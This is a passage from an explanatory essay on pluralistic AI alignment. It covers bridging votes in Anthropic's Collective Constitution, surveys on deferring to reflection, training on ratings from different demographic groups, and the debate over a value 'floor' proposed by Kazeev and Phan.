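Members of the public proposed and voted on the principles for Anthropic's Collective Constitution. Klingefjord and colleagues say the voting platform favours "bridging" statements, which have support in several opinion groups, over those with the most total votes.

Suppose 60 people support assisted dying and 40 oppose it. The statement "doctors may help terminally ill patients to die" gets agreement from 95% of supporters and 5% of opponents, or 59 people. "Patients should see a specialist in pain relief first" gets agreement from 55% of each camp, or 55 people. Bridging favours the second statement although it has fewer votes. This stops the larger camp from imposing its view, but it doesn't settle whether doctors may help patients to die.

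A principle can also win broad support because it is vague. One of the resulting principles was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". This leaves the chatbot to determine what is good, so the public has contributed very little.

People might instead agree on a way of settling their disagreements. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed about 1,000 Americans on whether good social policies come from each of seven sources: elected government, world-class experts, debate between well-meaning experts, long thought, maximising happiness, general consent, and the approval of friends and family. The sample came from an online work platform and wasn't nationally representative.

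On average, participants viewed all seven methods favourably. They were then asked to imagine a future society of brilliant, well-educated and well-meaning people whose method led to the opposite of the participant's own view on abortion. Average agreement fell but stayed positive for every method except the approval of friends and family.

Participants mostly expected these methods to produce results closer to their own views, which may explain some of their enthusiasm. In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found less agreement when the decision-makers' moral or political views differed from the participant's. Agreement was also much lower when the decision-makers were benevolent AIs rather than benevolent humans. *Aligned with who* describes a third survey, from 2023, in which people seemed more open to AI systems that follow such procedures, so the evidence is mixed.

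Approving of seven methods also doesn't settle which one to use when they conflict. Experts might conclude after a debate that assisted dying is acceptable, while voters reject it. Nobody can observe what an ideal society would decide, so a developer who defers to that decision has to rely on someone's prediction of it.

### Training on ratings from different groups

Developers can also try to preserve disagreement in the training data. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate a language model's replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, giving 5,475 ratings of each quality. People who rated the same reply disagreed in 85.3% of cases. This figure includes differences of a single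 point on a five-point scale, so it overstates how often people held opposing views.

The researchers then trained seven models on ratings from particular groups. Women's ratings led to less toxic replies than men's. Replies were more emotionally aware with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. These gaps were only about 3 to 5 percentage points. The researchers also compared five ways of handling disagreement about the same reply.

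| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Using every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority rating. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, so the result is evidence against majority voting but not against averaging. Requiring full agreement may have done badly partly because it left so little training data.

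Ali and colleagues also found a trade-off between goals. Training for low toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but training for both low toxicity and emotional awareness reduced it by only 0.159, with no clear extra gain in emotional awareness.

GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether any group felt better represented. Using all the ratings preserves disagreement in the data, but each trained model still responds to everybody in the same way, so its answers may not reflect that disagreement.

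### Do these targets avoid the problems of averages?

| Target | Does it match real people? | Is it coherent? | Does it treat minorities fairly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Yes, if it presents positions that people actually hold | Each position can be, even though they conflict | They get a hearing if their view counts as reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Yes, if it avoids stereotypes | As coherent as the view the user chooses | They can ask for their own view |
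| Moral graph | Each value comes from someone, but perhaps nobody holds all the winners | Majority judgments can form a cycle | Their values win only if others judge them wiser |
| Public principles | Many people may accept each one | Principles can clash in particular cases | Bridging helps them more than majority voting does |
| Deference to reflection | It may match nobody's present views | Depends on the procedure | Depends on the procedure |

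Overton pluralism can avoid the discursive dilemma. In the earlier dispute about a kind reply to a short story, for example, a chatbot could describe the three groups' positions separately, without contradicting itself or overruling anybody. But it would have to keep each position whole, because a summary that listed the most popular answer on each point would repeat the majority's contradiction.

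The moral graph is more vulnerable to cycles, because a separate majority vote decides each arrow between two values. Value A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A, as in Condorcet's cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in their graph. PageRank can rank the values despite a cycle, but adding a new value may then change the order of the existing ones.

### When the system has to act

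Presenting several views works only when the system is discussing a moral question, not when it has to act on one. Suppose a clinic where assisted dying is legal uses an AI system to sort its messages, and a terminally ill patient asks for an assessment. The system can either forward her request to a doctor or not, and if it replies only with a balanced summary of the debate, it has in effect refused. Steering the system toward one view doesn't solve this either, since the patient, her son and the clinic's owner may each want a different one.

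Someone therefore has to choose a rule for combining people's views, and the result may depend on whose views count as reasonable. Suppose that of 100 people, 45 accept assisted dying, 40 oppose it because patients might feel pressured, and 15 oppose it because only God should decide when a life ends. If everyone's view counts, opponents win 55 to 45. If the developer decides that a public service shouldn't act on religious reasons, supporters win 45 to 40.

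Letting the public vote on the limits doesn't remove the difficulty. The 45 supporters would have an incentive to exclude religious reasons, because that would make them the majority. Someone would also have to decide who could vote and how large a majority the limits needed.

Existing language models already express only some political positions. *POW* (2025) tested which ones, and found that the range varied between companies. Most models seemed unable to argue for the authoritarian left or the free-market, libertarian right. The companies may consider these positions too extreme, as *POW* suggests, but the positions may also just be rare in the training data.

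### The dispute over pluralism

Supporters of pluralism think AI systems should respect moral disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues argue that ordinary training treats differences between people as noise, even though those differences are useful information. They add that hearing diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that many modern societies value accepting competing views for its own sake. A chatbot that told millions of people that assisted dying is acceptable would take sides in a dispute their societies may not have settled.

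Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree that humanity has no single set of values, but they deny that AI should therefore reflect the values people have, because some widely held values do great harm. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults think raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In their view, representing every group's prejudices offers people a choice of biases instead of removing bias.

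Pluralists can reply that describing a view isn't recommending it, and that their framework already allows limits. A chatbot could explain why some parents favour smacking and present the evidence that it harms children. This reply is less convincing for steerable pluralism, because a chatbot that argues for smacking on request might persuade a parent to do it.

Kazeev and Phan instead propose a "floor" that no group's values can override. The AI should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, and should always be accurate, honest and lawful. They welcome Overton pluralism above the floor, for trade-offs that no external standard can settle, such as individualism versus collectivism. Assisted dying seems to be such a case, so their chatbot might answer the user much as a pluralist's chatbot would.

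Kazeev and Phan respond to the objection that this floor is itself a product of Western culture by arguing that every part of it depends on something other than opinion. Accuracy depends on reality, competence on results, and honesty on what the model itself represents as true. They use "lawfulness" to mean that rules apply predictably and impartially, not that every law is just.

This is a reasonable defence of the four standards, but the standards may not exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. Accuracy rules out the claim that same-sex attraction is an illness, but someone can condemn same-sex relationships on religious grounds without making a factual mistake. Kazeev and Phan note that 67 countries criminalise sex between people of the same sex. Rejecting the religious view takes a further moral principle, such as equal respect, and people disagree about those principles too.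 Kazeev and Phan's best answer is to defend such principles openly. They already propose that developers publish the floor and their reasons for it, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities can challenge it.

Other critics think preferences are the wrong basis for a target because they don't reveal the reasons behind them. Two people may both oppose assisted dying, one because she fears patients will feel pressured and the other because he thinks killing is always wrong. Better safeguards might change her mind but not his, and a system given only their preferences can't predict this. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore ask people about their values. Kazeev and Phan describe another proposal, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiates the standards it should follow.

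An interpreter who looks for the values behind people's preferences may get those values wrong. A woman who firmly opposes assisted dying might tell GPT-4 so and receive a card that lists compassion as her value. Klingefjord and colleagues can answer that participants edited their cards until they were satisfied, and that those who began with political slogans felt as well represented as everyone else.

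Kazeev and Phan object that negotiation could let people with harmful values write those values into the standards. Defenders of negotiation can reply that it also lets the people who would suffer from those values object. This protects them only if they take part in the negotiation and can refuse any standard, but that power would also let them block a standard that everyone else needs.
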